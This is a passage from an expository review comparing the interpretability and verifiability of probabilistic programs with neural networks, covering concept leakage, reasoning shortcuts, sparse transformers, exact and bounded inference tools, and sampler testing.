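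Another reply in the discussion is that with explicit structure, engineers know the algorithm that uses the model. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables in which each variable has a probability that depends on the variables pointing to it. If researchers took a neural network apart and discovered that it was running a known inference algorithm on an enormous Bayes net, they would count this as huge progress, even if they couldn't say what most of the nodes stood for. Engineers who use a Bayes net directly know from the start that the system combines evidence by the rules of probability, and they know which part is the model and which part is the inference algorithm.

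How much this helps depends on what the net contains. Without its inference algorithm, a Bayes net is a circuit of locally connected parts, like a neural network. A large enough Bayes net that allows deterministic nodes can encode almost any computation, including ones its builders would not want. People who know the algorithm can trace an individual conclusion but can't foresee the others, as with the million-node decision tree.

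### How large can a readable model get?

Some participants in the discussion suspected that any model simple enough to interpret would be too simple to be useful. As counterexamples, xuan offered three large pieces of software: the Unity game engine, which models a configurable physical world; RenderMan, which Pixar uses to model how light forms an image; and GLEAMviz, which simulates the spread of epidemics. There may be no one who fully understands any of them, but xuan considers them far more interpretable, and more useful, than learned neural models.

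These examples show that a model can be readable even if no one reader can hold all of it in mind. A programmer who needs to change how two objects collide in a game engine can look for the part that handles collisions and ignore the lighting. This is possible because teams of people divided the software into parts and chose the names as they built it. The examples are weaker evidence about software that a learning algorithm assembles, and xuan acknowledged that automatic program synthesis was still in its infancy.

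Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, accepted in the same discussion that a probabilistic model might match a neural network with fewer parts. But he objected that "fewer" could still mean millions, billions or trillions of nodes for a system with general intelligence. Such a system would have to know that tires are usually black, which clothes are in poor taste after a certain date, and when to try a particular inequality in a mathematical proof. A readable program for drawing handwritten characters is little evidence that a model perhaps a billion times as complicated would be readable. It would also be hard to name the half-formed intuitions of a great physicist. Byrnes agreed that the structured model would be easier to read, but expected serious problems with both.

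A later review of Wentworth's post compares a probabilistic program that needs M unlabeled parameters for a task with a neural network that needs N. If M is 5 and N is 5,000, the program is plainly more interpretable and the post's title is wrong. If M is a trillion and N is a quadrillion, the program may still be more interpretable in some sense, but people can't read either of them. The reviewer suggests retitling the post to say that logical and probabilistic systems can also be giant inscrutable messes.

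*Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?* (Byrnes, 2025) raises the same problem about source code. If programmers write facts such as the color of tires directly into an AI system, the source code will become so long and complicated that it is basically inscrutable, because there are many types of tires, some aren't black, and black ones stop looking black when they get muddy. The alternative is a short, legible algorithm that learns such facts, but neural networks already have learning algorithms like that.

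This objection is stronger against a single readable model of everything than against a model of one domain. A robot arm's world model might need shapes, weights, friction and the positions of nearby people, but it could leave out clothing and mathematics. Game engines and epidemic simulators suggest that models of this size can stay manageable. A kitchen would be harder to model than a game world or an epidemic, because people keep bringing new things into it.

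*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a 2023 essay by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, says the search for more readable alternatives is largely a distraction. It argues that neural networks are hard to understand because of the domain they learn from. Language can describe anything that exists, could exist or could never exist, so any model that predicted human text as well as GPT-4 would need representations about as complicated as GPT-4's. The essay also argues that matrices are comparatively convenient to study because they work in synchronized steps and engineers can read every number in them. In a network of artificial neurons built as physical devices, just measuring the strength of a connection could be a major undertaking.

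1a3orn cites evidence that matrices can be understood, including neurons that respond to Pokémon or to Catholicism and an edit that made a language model treat the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome. 1a3orn also concedes that the vast majority of GPT-4's weights were unexplained. The essay's main prediction is hard to test because no structured model predicts text nearly as well as GPT-4. A stronger version, that the domain accounts for all of the difficulty, can be tested at a smaller scale. It implies that two models with the same training data and the same accuracy should be equally hard to read, whatever their structure. Experiments with sparse language models, described below, are evidence against it.

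### When a concept carries extra information

How accurately a variable's name describes it can depend on how designers train the part that computes it. They can train a car's lane detector to find lane boundaries, or train it together with the rest of the car's software to drive well. If they train only for driving performance, nothing in the training requires the variable called "lane boundary" to track lane boundaries.

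A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that first estimates a set of human-named concepts, such as "hot" and "sharp", and then computes its answer from those estimates. Users can see which concepts led to the answer and correct any estimate that looks wrong. This design is supposed to combine the accuracy of a learned system with the readable vocabulary of a structured one.

In practice, the estimates often carry more information than their names suggest, which researchers call leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) demonstrates it in a small synthetic experiment. The models had to learn two concepts, each true or false, and give a positive answer if at least one was true. The experiment compared a "hard" model, which passes on only true or false, with two "soft" models, which pass on a number. The soft models differed in how much weight training gave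 to getting the concepts right. Leakage appeared as extra structure in the distribution of those numbers.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the mug robot must refuse to grasp anything hot or sharp, and that half of all objects are hot and, independently, half are sharp. The network gives a "hot" score of 0.95 to every hot object, 0.30 to cold, sharp objects, and 0.05 to cold, blunt ones. With the usual cutoff of 0.5, the score identifies hot objects with 100 percent accuracy. But with a cutoff of 0.2, the same score perfectly separates the objects the robot should refuse from those it may grasp. Knowing only whether an object is actually hot would give the right answer at most 75 percent of the time, because half of the cold objects are sharp.

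*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) gives definitions that fit this example. Inter-concept leakage occurs when the estimate of one concept contains more information about another than the true labels do, as the "hot" score does about sharpness. Task leakage occurs when the estimate contains more information about the final answer than the true concept does, or I(Ĉ;Y) > I(C;Y). Here Ĉ is the estimate, C is the true concept, Y is the answer, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In the robot example, the true concept supplies about 0.31 bits of information about whether to refuse, and the leaky score supplies the full 0.81 bits.

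Leakage matters most when people try to use the readable part. Suppose an engineer sees that a cold knife has a "hot" score of 0.30 and corrects the score to zero. If the last stage of the network has come to rely on that score alone, the robot now picks up the knife, so her accurate correction has made its behavior worse. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that human edits to a leaky model may reduce its accuracy in this way because they supply only the intended information.

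*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* measures leakage as the accuracy a model achieves beyond the best possible accuracy from the true concepts. This measure would detect no leakage in the robot, because knowing for certain whether each object is hot and whether it is sharp is already enough to be right every time. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) offers a measure that would detect it. This measure compares a simple classifier trained on the estimated concepts with one trained on the true concepts, starting with the concept least correlated with the answer and adding the others in order of correlation. For the robot, the gap between the two classifiers would already be visible with "hot" alone.

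One remedy is to round every estimate to true or false before computing the answer. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models of this kind, and rounding would remove the leak in the robot example. But rounding discards information that may be useful, especially if the list of concepts is incomplete. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) accepts some task leakage, if it is well controlled, to preserve accuracy when the concepts are insufficient, but considers leakage between concepts always undesirable. That distinction seems reasonable where people only want accurate answers. For verification, even useful leakage is a problem, because an inspector who reads the concepts will miss part of what determines the behavior.

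### Right answers from the wrong symbols

Leakage adds information to an otherwise correct concept. A system can also give its symbols the wrong meanings and still produce the right answers, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. This can happen in neuro-symbolic systems, where a neural network turns raw data into symbols and explicit rules derive answers from them.

Suppose a network reads images of handwritten digits and a fixed rule adds them up. During training, the system sees only the images and the correct sums, never the identity of a digit. The training set contains four kinds of pairs: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. The sums of 0 and 1 force the network to read zeros and ones correctly. For the other digits, it needs only a reading of "2" and "3" that adds up to 5 and a reading of "2" and "4" that adds up to 6. If it reads each digit consistently, six solutions satisfy all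 four sums:

| Image of 2 | Image of 3 | Image of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 |

Every row gets all the training sums right, but only the third reads the digits correctly. A system that learned the fourth row would add a 3 and a 4 and get 5. An inspector who read its rule would find correct addition, and a proof that the rule adds correctly would be valid, but it wouldn't show that the system reads the digits correctly.

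*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Teso and colleagues, 2023) analyzes shortcuts as unintended optima of the training objective. In its driving example, a car must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. A network can confuse the two and still make the right decisions, because the car must stop in both cases. But if the same network is later used with a rule that lets emergency vehicles pass red lights, the vehicle could mistake a pedestrian for a red light and keep driving. The paper examines several remedies and concludes that shortcuts are difficult to deal with.

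In the digit example, adding just one kind of pair, 3 + 4, would rule out all five wrong solutions, as would labeling the images of 2. Real systems may have many more symbols, and the people training them may not know which examples are missing. Explicit rules help because, at least in small cases, an engineer can use them to list the alternative readings that fit the data and then collect the examples that distinguish them.

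*Why are neuro-symbolic systems not considered when it comes to AI Safety?* (2025), a question on an online AI safety forum, suggests a system called HOUDINI, which searches for programs that combine trainable neural networks through standard operations, such as applying one function to every item in a list. People could understand how the functions fit together even if each one remained a network. One participant replied with a link to Wentworth's post, and another wrote that nobody knows of a neuro-symbolic architecture that is meaningfully safer than deep learning. Reasoning shortcuts are a concrete reason for that skepticism, because people learn little from seeing how the parts fit together if they don't know what each part means.

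### Do people notice errors in a transparent model?

Even when every name is accurate, people still have to use what they see. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants predicted New York City apartment prices with the help of a simple statistical model. Some saw how the model weighted each feature, while others saw only the model's inputs and prediction. The model used either two features or eight. The researchers kept the predictions the same across conditions, so any difference in behavior had to come from the presentation.

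Participants who could see inside the two-feature model were better at predicting its output, which supports the readability premise for very small models. But seeing inside didn't lead people to follow the model's predictions more closely when that would have helped them. It also made them worse at noticing and correcting large mistakes, such as those the model made on apartments with an unusual combination of features. The researchers suspect information overload: people who were busy with the weights paid less attention to the unusual apartments.

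The participants were lay people making quick estimates, and an engineer auditing a robot's software would have more time and better tools. The study also compared two views of one simple model, so it doesn't show that people would do better with a large neural network. But it does undermine the assumption that people who can predict a model's output can also tell when that output is wrong. That takes knowledge of the world, and a price model's weights don't show whether three bathrooms make sense in a one-bedroom apartment. Similarly, participants in Lincoln Laboratory's temporal logic experiments could see every symbol of a specification but often missed what it allowed.

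People have also tested models whose parts had no names. A topic model is a probabilistic model that treats each document as a mixture of topics and learns from the texts which words belong to each topic. In *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009), Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues showed people a topic's most probable words mixed with one word that didn't belong. If people could pick out that word, the topic was probably coherent. Models that were better at predicting unseen text sometimes had topics that made less sense to people. Although these were structured generative models, the topics they learned as latent variables still needed interpreting. In a discussion of transformers, xuan suggested that methods for evaluating topics might also be useful for the components of neural networks.

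### Sparse language models

Designers can impose structure on a neural network without deciding what any part of it means. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI by limiting the number of connections. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. When each neuron has few connections, a concept can't easily be spread over many neurons, so the researchers hoped that each part would have a simpler function.

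The researchers tested the models on 20 simple choices between two ways of continuing a piece of code, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each choice, they searched for the smallest circuit (a set of connected parts) that could still do the task when every other part was frozen at its average activity. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary "dense" models with the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Removing the circuit and keeping the rest of the network severely harmed performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

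The sparse and dense models in this comparison had about the same loss, so the result contradicts the strong version of 1a3orn's argument. If a change in structure makes circuits so much smaller, the domain can't account for all of the difficulty. The result doesn't show whether the same would hold for a model trained on the full range of human writing.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects that a string has opened, and another is positive for a double quotation mark and negative for a single one. Later in the network, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines which mark closes it. The researchers named these neurons after training and checked the names by changing the neurons' activity. Some nodes in the circuits did not keep the same meaning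 across all the training data.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the preceding text. A high average indicates that the list is nested inside another. Gao and colleagues realized that this method should fail on long lists. In simplified numbers, two opening brackets among ten tokens (the units of text a model processes) give an average of 0.2, while one gives 0.1. Two among a hundred tokens give only 0.02, so a long nested list can have a lower average than a short flat one. The complete sparse model did fail in this way, as did dense models of similar ability.

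The researchers read the mechanism, deduced an error they had not seen, and then found it. That prediction is better evidence of readability than a small circuit or a plausible name. But interpreting each of the three circuits by hand took a researcher about a day, and the team chose those three because the circuits looked simple.

Sparsity also reduces capability. With the total number of parameters held fixed, sparser models had smaller circuits but higher loss. Larger models improved the trade-off, but the researchers had difficulty preserving interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They call the models "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and think they are unlikely ever to reach the capabilities of leading systems. One reason for the inefficiency is that standard hardware uses time and memory on the zeros too. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero, a model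 with ten million nonzero weights has ten billion weights in total. As a possible workaround, the team trained sparse models to imitate existing dense ones, with translation layers between the two, but the results are preliminary.

A small circuit explains a model's behavior on one task, but a weight in it may do something else on other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether individual weights have a describable role across a model's whole training distribution. They removed one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. They then used a language model to write short programs meant to describe those passages. For one weight, the affected passages clustered around words such as "called", "shouted" and "voice".

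To test a description, they removed the weight everywhere and put it back only where the description applied. For example, if removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010, and putting it back in the described places leaves the loss 0.0002 above normal, the description recovers 80 percent of the effect. A description passed if it recovered at least 75 percent of the effect, if putting the weight back everywhere else recovered at most 25 percent, and if the description applied to no more than half of the text. The last condition excludes descriptions such as "everywhere".

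The test covered two sparse models and two dense ones. One sparse model came from Gao and colleagues, and the other from a 2026 project by Drori, which also trained a dense model with the same architecture on the same collection of simple stories. The other dense model was Pythia-70m, a small general language model.

| Model | Passed on the text used to write the description | Passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten further samples |
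|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The figures are shares of the nonzero weights that the researchers sampled. The two Drori models give the fairest comparison because they differ mainly in sparsity, and the sparse one has about six times as many reliably describable weights. In the sparse models, roughly a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed. The dense models had few such weights, perhaps because they spread each function over many weights. If so, testing single weights may understate how well analysts could understand dense models in larger units.

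Even in the best case, 85 percent of the working weights had no reliable short description. A description that passed covers only when a weight matters, not what it contributes in those cases. But the drop from the first column to the last shows how many plausible descriptions fail when someone checks them on enough new text. The author of a probabilistic program can use the name "mug" without putting it through a similar test.

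## What can be ruled out or proved in a probabilistic program

A misleading variable name can fool a reader, but it doesn't change what a program computes. Engineers can therefore make some results impossible, and prove limits on the probability of others, whatever the variables are called.

### Hypotheses with probability zero

The simplest way to rule something out is to give it a prior probability of zero, because zero times any likelihood is still zero. If the prior in a household robot's program puts every cup on a table, the program will never infer from an image that a cup is in midair.

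Suppose someone picks up a cup, and the robot's depth camera measures its base at 20 centimeters above the table. The camera's typical error is 2 centimeters. The program still concludes that the cup is on the table and treats the reading as an extraordinary measurement error. Further readings don't change this conclusion, because the program gives "held in midair" a prior probability of zero. If the designers had instead set that prior to 0.001, and each independent reading were 20 times as probable for a held cup as for a resting one, the posterior would be 0.02 after one reading, 0.29 after two and 0.89 after three. Statisticians call the advice to reserve zero for logically impossible things Cromwell's rule.

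When the constraint is true, it improves the robot's other conclusions. If a bowl hides the base of a cup, the program can still infer the height of the base, because the base has to be level with the table. A filter on the output of a learned system could reject a report of a floating cup, but it couldn't supply a better estimate.

The constraint also holds when inference is poor enough that a sampler's other probabilities are badly wrong, as long as the software implements the method correctly. In sequential Monte Carlo, every particle is one run of the program, so even with only ten particles, none contains a floating cup. Markov chain Monte Carlo rejects every move to a state with probability zero.

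However, limiting what the robot can conclude does not limit what it can do. A robot that cannot represent a held cup may reach for the table and hit someone's arm. To exclude an action, designers have to assign zero probability to the action itself. Staton's program that bans long words from a language model's text does this. But with guess-and-check sampling, the program just discards texts that break the rule, as a filter around an ordinary language model would. Assigning zero probability to outputs is therefore weak support for the premise of constraint.

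### A proof with two sensors

Most requirements allow a small probability of failure. Suppose a machine has a fault with probability 0.01, and two sensors monitor it. Each sensor fires with probability 0.95 if there is a fault and 0.02 if there is none. Given whether there is a fault, the sensors err independently. An alarm sounds only if both fire. The requirement is that the alarm sounds with probability at most 0.001 when there is no fault.

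```
@gen
def monitor():
    fault = bernoulli(0.01) @ "fault"
    chance = 0.95 if fault else 0.02
    first = bernoulli(chance) @ "first"
    second = bernoulli(chance) @ "second"
    return first and second
```

The program makes three yes-or-no choices, so it can run in eight ways:

| Fault | First sensor | Second sensor | Probability of the run | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Fires | Fires | 0.99 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.000396 | Yes |
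| No | Fires | Silent | 0.99 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.019404 | No |
| No | Silent | Fires | 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.019404 | No |
| No | Silent | Silent | 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.950796 | No |
| Yes | Fires | Fires | 0.01 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.009025 | Yes |
| Yes | Fires | Silent | 0.01 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.000475 | No |
| Yes | Silent | Fires | 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.000475 | No |
| Yes | Silent | Silent | 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000025 | No |

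The probabilities add up to 1, so the table covers every possible run. The four runs without a fault have a total probability of 0.99, and the alarm sounds in only one of them, which has probability 0.000396. The probability of a false alarm is 0.000396 / 0.99 = 0.0004. This is below 0.001, which proves the requirement. The same table shows that the alarm misses a fault with probability 0.000975 / 0.01 = 0.0975, and that an alarm indicates a real fault with probability 0.009025 / 0.009421, or about 0.96.

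The proof depends on how often a sensor fires by mistake, but not on how often faults occur. If each sensor fires by mistake with probability q, two independent sensors do so together with probability q², which stays within the limit for any q up to about 0.0316. An engineer who is unsure of the figure 0.02 can therefore still rely on the result if she is confident that the true value is below 0.03. The proof also assumes that the sensors' mistakes are independent, which may not be true if they share a power supply.

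Missing almost a tenth of all faults is a lot, so the engineer might add a third sensor and sound the alarm when at least two fire. The probability of a miss falls to 0.00725, but the probability of a false alarm rises to 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.001184, which violates the requirement. The engineer can see this immediately by calculating, while detecting so small an excess by testing would take on the order of a hundred thousand trials with no fault present.

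### Exact answers for larger programs

Listing every run soon becomes impractical, because each yes-or-no choice doubles the number of runs. A version of the program with twenty sensors has more than two million runs. *SPPL* (Saad, Rinard and Mansinghka, 2020) introduced a language that avoids listing them by translating each program into a graph of sums and products.

In the graph for two sensors, a sum node at the top mixes two cases, "fault" with weight 0.01 and "no fault" with weight 0.99. Under each case is a product node that joins the two sensors, which are independent within that case. To find the probability that both sensors fire, a computer starts with the probabilities at the bottom, multiplies them at the product nodes and adds the weighted results at the top:

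0.01 × 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.009421.

Researchers call such graphs probabilistic circuits, and the best known are sum-product networks. With twenty sensors, the circuit needs about 45 nodes: one sum, two products, and, under each product, a leaf for the fault and one for each sensor. Saad and colleagues prove that the time to answer queries like "all twenty sensors fire", which restrict each variable separately, grows in proportion to the number of nodes.

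They also prove that conditioning one of their expressions on any event with positive probability produces another expression of the same kind. In one example, a student is equally likely to come from India, where grades go up to 10, or from the United States, where they go up to 4. Ten percent of the Indian students and 15 percent of the American ones have perfect grades, and the other grades are spread evenly over the scale. An observer then learns that the student is either an American with a grade above 3 or someone with a grade strictly between 8 and 10. The system deletes the branch for a perfect Indian grade, which is now impossible. The remaining Indian branch has probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.09, and the American branches have probability 0.5 × (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.25) ≈ 0.181. The student is therefore Indian with probability 0.33. This answer is exact even though grades vary continuously,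 so a proof that uses it doesn't have to account for sampling error.

The circuit stays small when many parts of a program are independent or repeat one another, because the software can store identical parts once. For a model of a hidden state that changes over time, sharing these parts reduced the circuit from about 29 quadrillion nodes to 1,787. For a small hiring model with little repetition, it saved only 6 nodes out of 33.

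The fairness tests in the same paper come closest to verifying an AI system. They use machine-learned decision trees that decide whom to hire. A second program generates random applicants. A tree counts as fair if the probability of hiring a qualified minority applicant, divided by the probability of hiring any other qualified applicant, is greater than 1 − ε. If ε is 0.1 and the tree hires 40 percent of other qualified applicants, it must hire more than 36 percent of qualified minority applicants.

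Combining five trees with three models of the applicants gave fifteen tasks. SPPL took between 0.01 and 0.12 seconds on each and judged eight of them fair. VeriFair, which estimates the probabilities by sampling, took between 0.9 and 152 seconds. FairSquare, which approximates them with geometric volumes, took between 1.4 and 264 seconds and ran out of time on one task. The tools that finished a task agreed on its verdict. These results support the premise of checkability, but the system checked was a learned one that happens to have a simple form. Each verdict also depends on the program that generates the applicants. One 16-node tree was fair when the applicants' features were independent and unfair under the other two models.

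SPPL gains this speed by restricting what programs can express. It excludes unbounded loops, calculations that combine several random quantities into one number, and most continuous priors on a distribution's parameters. It therefore could not handle the neural networks and support vector machines in the full set of fairness tests, a third of which were decision trees. It also could not express the curve-fitting programs of Becker and colleagues, which draw a curve's coefficients from continuous distributions. A programmer can sometimes get around these limits by replacing a continuous quantity with a few representative values, but the answer is then exact only for the simplified program.

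*Stochastic Summaries* (Stanek and Murali, 2026) extends exact inference to some programs with unlimited recursion. Its language, Tali, describes tree-shaped data. Suppose a program produces a leaf with probability 0.6 and otherwise a branch, which leads to two new trees made in the same way. The program can produce infinitely many different trees. But if the observed tree is one branch with two leaves, the program must have made exactly three choices, and the probability of the tree is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.144. Before a program runs, Tali's compiler checks its types and accepts it only if the observation limits the recursion in this way. The compiler then produces a circuit for that observation. Tali has no general command for conditioning on an observation, so it is better suited to analyzing complete data structures than to analyzing a robot's partial view of a room.

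### Why no method works for every program

Some programs have no small circuit. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayes nets is NP-hard, so a fast method that worked on every Bayes net would also quickly solve a large family of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

The reason is that a Bayes net can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose a puzzle has thirty unknowns, each true or false, and a list of conditions on them. A net can represent the unknowns as fair coin tosses and add a final node that is true exactly when every condition holds. The probability that this node is true is the number of solutions divided by 2³⁰, so anyone who can tell whether it is above zero can tell whether the puzzle has a solution.

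Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even approximating a conditional probability to within any fixed error below 0.5 is NP-hard. An estimate that rough would still be enough to solve the puzzle. The method is to condition the net on the final node being true and estimate the probability that the first unknown is true. Assuming the puzzle has a solution, an estimate of 0.5 or more means the real probability is above zero, so the unknown is true in at least one solution. A lower estimate means the real probability is below one, so the unknown is false in at least one solution. Fixing that value and repeating the step for the other unknowns produces a complete solution after thirty estimates.

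Both theorems are about the worst case, and the hiring models show that useful cases can be easy. But it is hard to know in advance whether a given program will be easy. Saad and colleagues point out that the difficulty of exact inference depends on a net's treewidth, a measure of how tangled its dependencies are, and that computing the treewidth is itself hard. Neural network verification is also hard in the worst case, so these theorems don't by themselves favor either kind of system. They do show that writing a model as a probabilistic program isn't enough to make its consequences easy to compute.

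### Bounds instead of exact answers

When exact inference fails, a tool may still be able to compute an interval that is certain to contain the answer. *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming* (Beutner, Ong and Zaiser, 2022) presents such a tool, GuBPI, for languages that can express any computable model.

They illustrate the need for it with a lost pedestrian who starts somewhere between 0 and 3 kilometers from home. The pedestrian repeatedly walks a random distance of up to 1 kilometer in a random direction along the road until reaching home. A step counter then shows a total of 1.1 kilometers, with a typical error of 0.1. The task is to infer how far from home the walk started. The program is only a few lines long, but it can make an unlimited number of random choices. Two standard sampling methods, run in two established systems, gave clearly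 different answers. The exact methods of the time could not settle which answer was right because they did not accept programs with unlimited recursion.

GuBPI replaces each random number with a range. For example, suppose a robot makes two moves, each of a random length between 0 and 1 meter, and the question is how likely the total is to be at most 1.2 meters. Dividing the possible lengths of each move into ten equal ranges gives 100 combinations, each with probability 0.01. In 64 of them, even the longest possible total is within 1.2 meters. In 21 others, even the shortest is over 1.2 meters. In the remaining 15, the total could be within the limit or over it, so the probability must lie between 0.64 and 0.79. The exact value is 0.68, and smaller ranges would bring the bounds closer to it.

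For programs with observations, GuBPI also computes a range for each run's weight, which measures how well the run agrees with the data. It can't follow an endless recursion, so it uses a type system to bound the results and weights of all the runs it hasn't explored. Without a bound on their weights, unexplored runs could outweigh the explored ones. Beutner and colleagues prove that the true posterior lies within the computed bounds and that, under mild conditions, the bounds can be made as tight as desired.

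GuBPI took 84 minutes to compute bounds for the pedestrian problem. The bounds proved that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, run in the language Pyro, had produced a wrong answer after about an hour. The answer from importance sampling lay within the bounds, which makes it plausible but doesn't prove it correct.

Guarantees of this kind still depend on the tools that compute them. Beutner and colleagues compared GuBPI with an earlier tool that also bounds probabilities, and noted three tests in which their bounds contradicted each other. In one, the earlier tool put a probability between 0.55 and 0.56, while GuBPI put it between 0.0003 and 0.0004. A simulation with a million samples agreed with GuBPI. PSI, an exact tool, stops loops after a fixed number of rounds, so on one program it gave a distribution with a spike at 10, where it had cut the loop off. That result is correct for the shortened program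 but not for the original.

GuBPI's main weakness is the number of range combinations. Ten moves with ten ranges each would give ten billion combinations, and programs with many branches add further cases. GuBPI took 39 seconds on a simple mixture model with one dimension, but four hours with two. Beutner and colleagues recommend it mainly for testing inference software on small models. *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* (Zaiser, Murawski and Ong, 2024) addresses the narrower problem of programs whose variables are discrete.

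### Proofs that cover every number of rounds

The two-sensor proof covers one program with fixed numbers. Engineers often want a result for a whole family of programs, such as a communication protocol that has to work for messages of any length. *Caesar* (Schröer, Batz and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool of the same name, developed over five years, that proves limits for such families.

Their main example is a protocol that sends a message in packets over an unreliable channel. Each attempt to send a packet fails with probability 0.01. The protocol retries a failed packet up to a maximum number of attempts, t, and then gives up on the whole message. For a message of n packets, the limit on the probability of giving up is

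1 − (1 − 0.01ᵗ)ⁿ.

For a thousand packets, this is just under 0.001 with three attempts and about 0.095 with two. Because t and n appear as symbols, one proof covers every combination of their values, which no list of runs could do.

To prove a limit for a loop, someone has to supply an invariant, a formula that gives a limit from any point in the loop. For example, a program might toss a fair coin until it lands tails and count the heads. If the count is now c, the expected final count should be c + 1 while the program is still tossing and c once it has stopped. To check the first part, one follows a single toss, which is equally likely to land heads or tails. The formula gives c + 2 for the new state after heads and c after tails. The average is c + 1, as required, and this one step covers any number of tosses. If the user forgets that the program can stop and writes c + 1 for both cases,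 the average becomes c + 1.5, so the check fails and Caesar marks the formula as the likely problem.

Caesar turns such checks into a logical formula and passes it to Z3, an automated solver, which may return a proof, a counterexample or "unknown". To disprove a limit, a user can follow a loop for a fixed number of rounds. If the failures in those rounds already exceed the limit, the full program exceeds it too. This shortcut can't soundly prove the limit, because later rounds could add more failures. Caesar warns users when they apply a shortcut to a claim it can't soundly support.

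No tool can do this for every program. Even deciding whether a probabilistic program stops with probability 1 is harder than the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve in general. Schröer and colleagues do have a method that always finds an answer for a restricted class of linear programs. Their successful cases are mostly randomized algorithms, including protocols for computers to agree on a value or take turns using a resource. These are far smaller and more discrete than a model that explains camera images. The team expects difficulties with machine learning software because such software relies heavily on continuous distributions, which Caesar handles only through extra encodings. The team also plans to automate the search for invariants, partly with language models.

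*Quantitative Verification of Omega-regular Properties in Probabilistic Programming* (2025) extends proofs from a program's final result to its whole execution. Omega-regular properties describe how a system behaves over unlimited time, such as "the robot always returns to its charger eventually". The paper introduces certificates that bound the probability that such a property holds, given the observations, and an algorithm that searches for them automatically.

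### Checking a sampler by simulation

Most probabilistic programs of practical size rely on samplers, whose guarantees hold only in the long run. If someone stops a sampler early, a bound proved for the exact posterior may not hold for the number it returns.

Simulation-based calibration tests a sampler without needing the correct posterior. The tester draws a value from the prior, for example a cup's position, and uses the program to simulate data from it. The sampler receives only the data and returns, say, nine guesses of the position. The tester counts how many guesses are smaller than the true value, and this count, called the rank, can be anything from 0 to 9. After many repetitions with new positions and data, each of the ten ranks should occur about equally often.

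*Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) proves that the ranks are uniform when inference is exact. Once the data are fixed, the true position is a random draw from the posterior, with the same distribution as the nine guesses. It is therefore equally likely to be in any place when all ten are put in order. If a sampler is overconfident, its guesses cluster too tightly, so the true position falls outside the cluster too often and ranks 0 and 9 become too common.

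Passing the test does not prove that the sampler is correct. A sampler that ignored the data and always returned draws from the prior would also pass, because its draws and the true value would come from the same distribution. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) describes the method as a test of internal consistency. The test also can't show whether the program describes the world, because the simulated data come from the program itself.

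Calibration also tests inference poorly on rare events. A thousand simulations of the two-sensor program would include only about ten faults, so the test would provide little evidence about inference in the cases that matter most. Calibration can also be slow, because each simulation requires a complete run of inference. For the lost pedestrian, it ran for 32 hours without a clear result, and Beutner and colleagues estimate that a conclusive test would take more than 300 hours. On the two-dimensional mixture model, however, calibration took an hour and a half, while GuBPI took four hours to compute guaranteed bounds.

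### Errors in the software

A sampler can also be wrong because of a programming error. An abstract for a talk at POPL 2018, a programming languages conference, calls probabilistic programming systems "infamously difficult to test". Their results are random, so a surprising output may not indicate an error, and even a faulty system may produce the expected output. Often nobody knows what the right output would be.

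*Testing Probabilistic Programming Systems* (Dutta, Legunsen and colleagues, 2018) first examines 118 errors that developers had already fixed in three systems, Edward, Pyro and Stan. Thirty-five were mistakes in inference algorithms and related mathematics, such as omitting a term from a formula or counting data twice, and these tended to produce wrong but plausible answers. Another 38 involved data of an unexpected shape or parameters outside the permitted range. The rest were numerical errors and mistakes in using the underlying programming language.

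The researchers then built ProbFuzz, a tool that looks for new errors automatically. It starts with a template of a simple model, fills the gaps with random distributions and data, and translates the resulting program for each of the three systems. It checks for crashes and invalid numbers, and compares the systems' answers with one another and, where possible, with an exact solution. ProbFuzz generated a thousand programs from each of four templates for each system, and the researchers inspected a sample of the suspicious results by hand.

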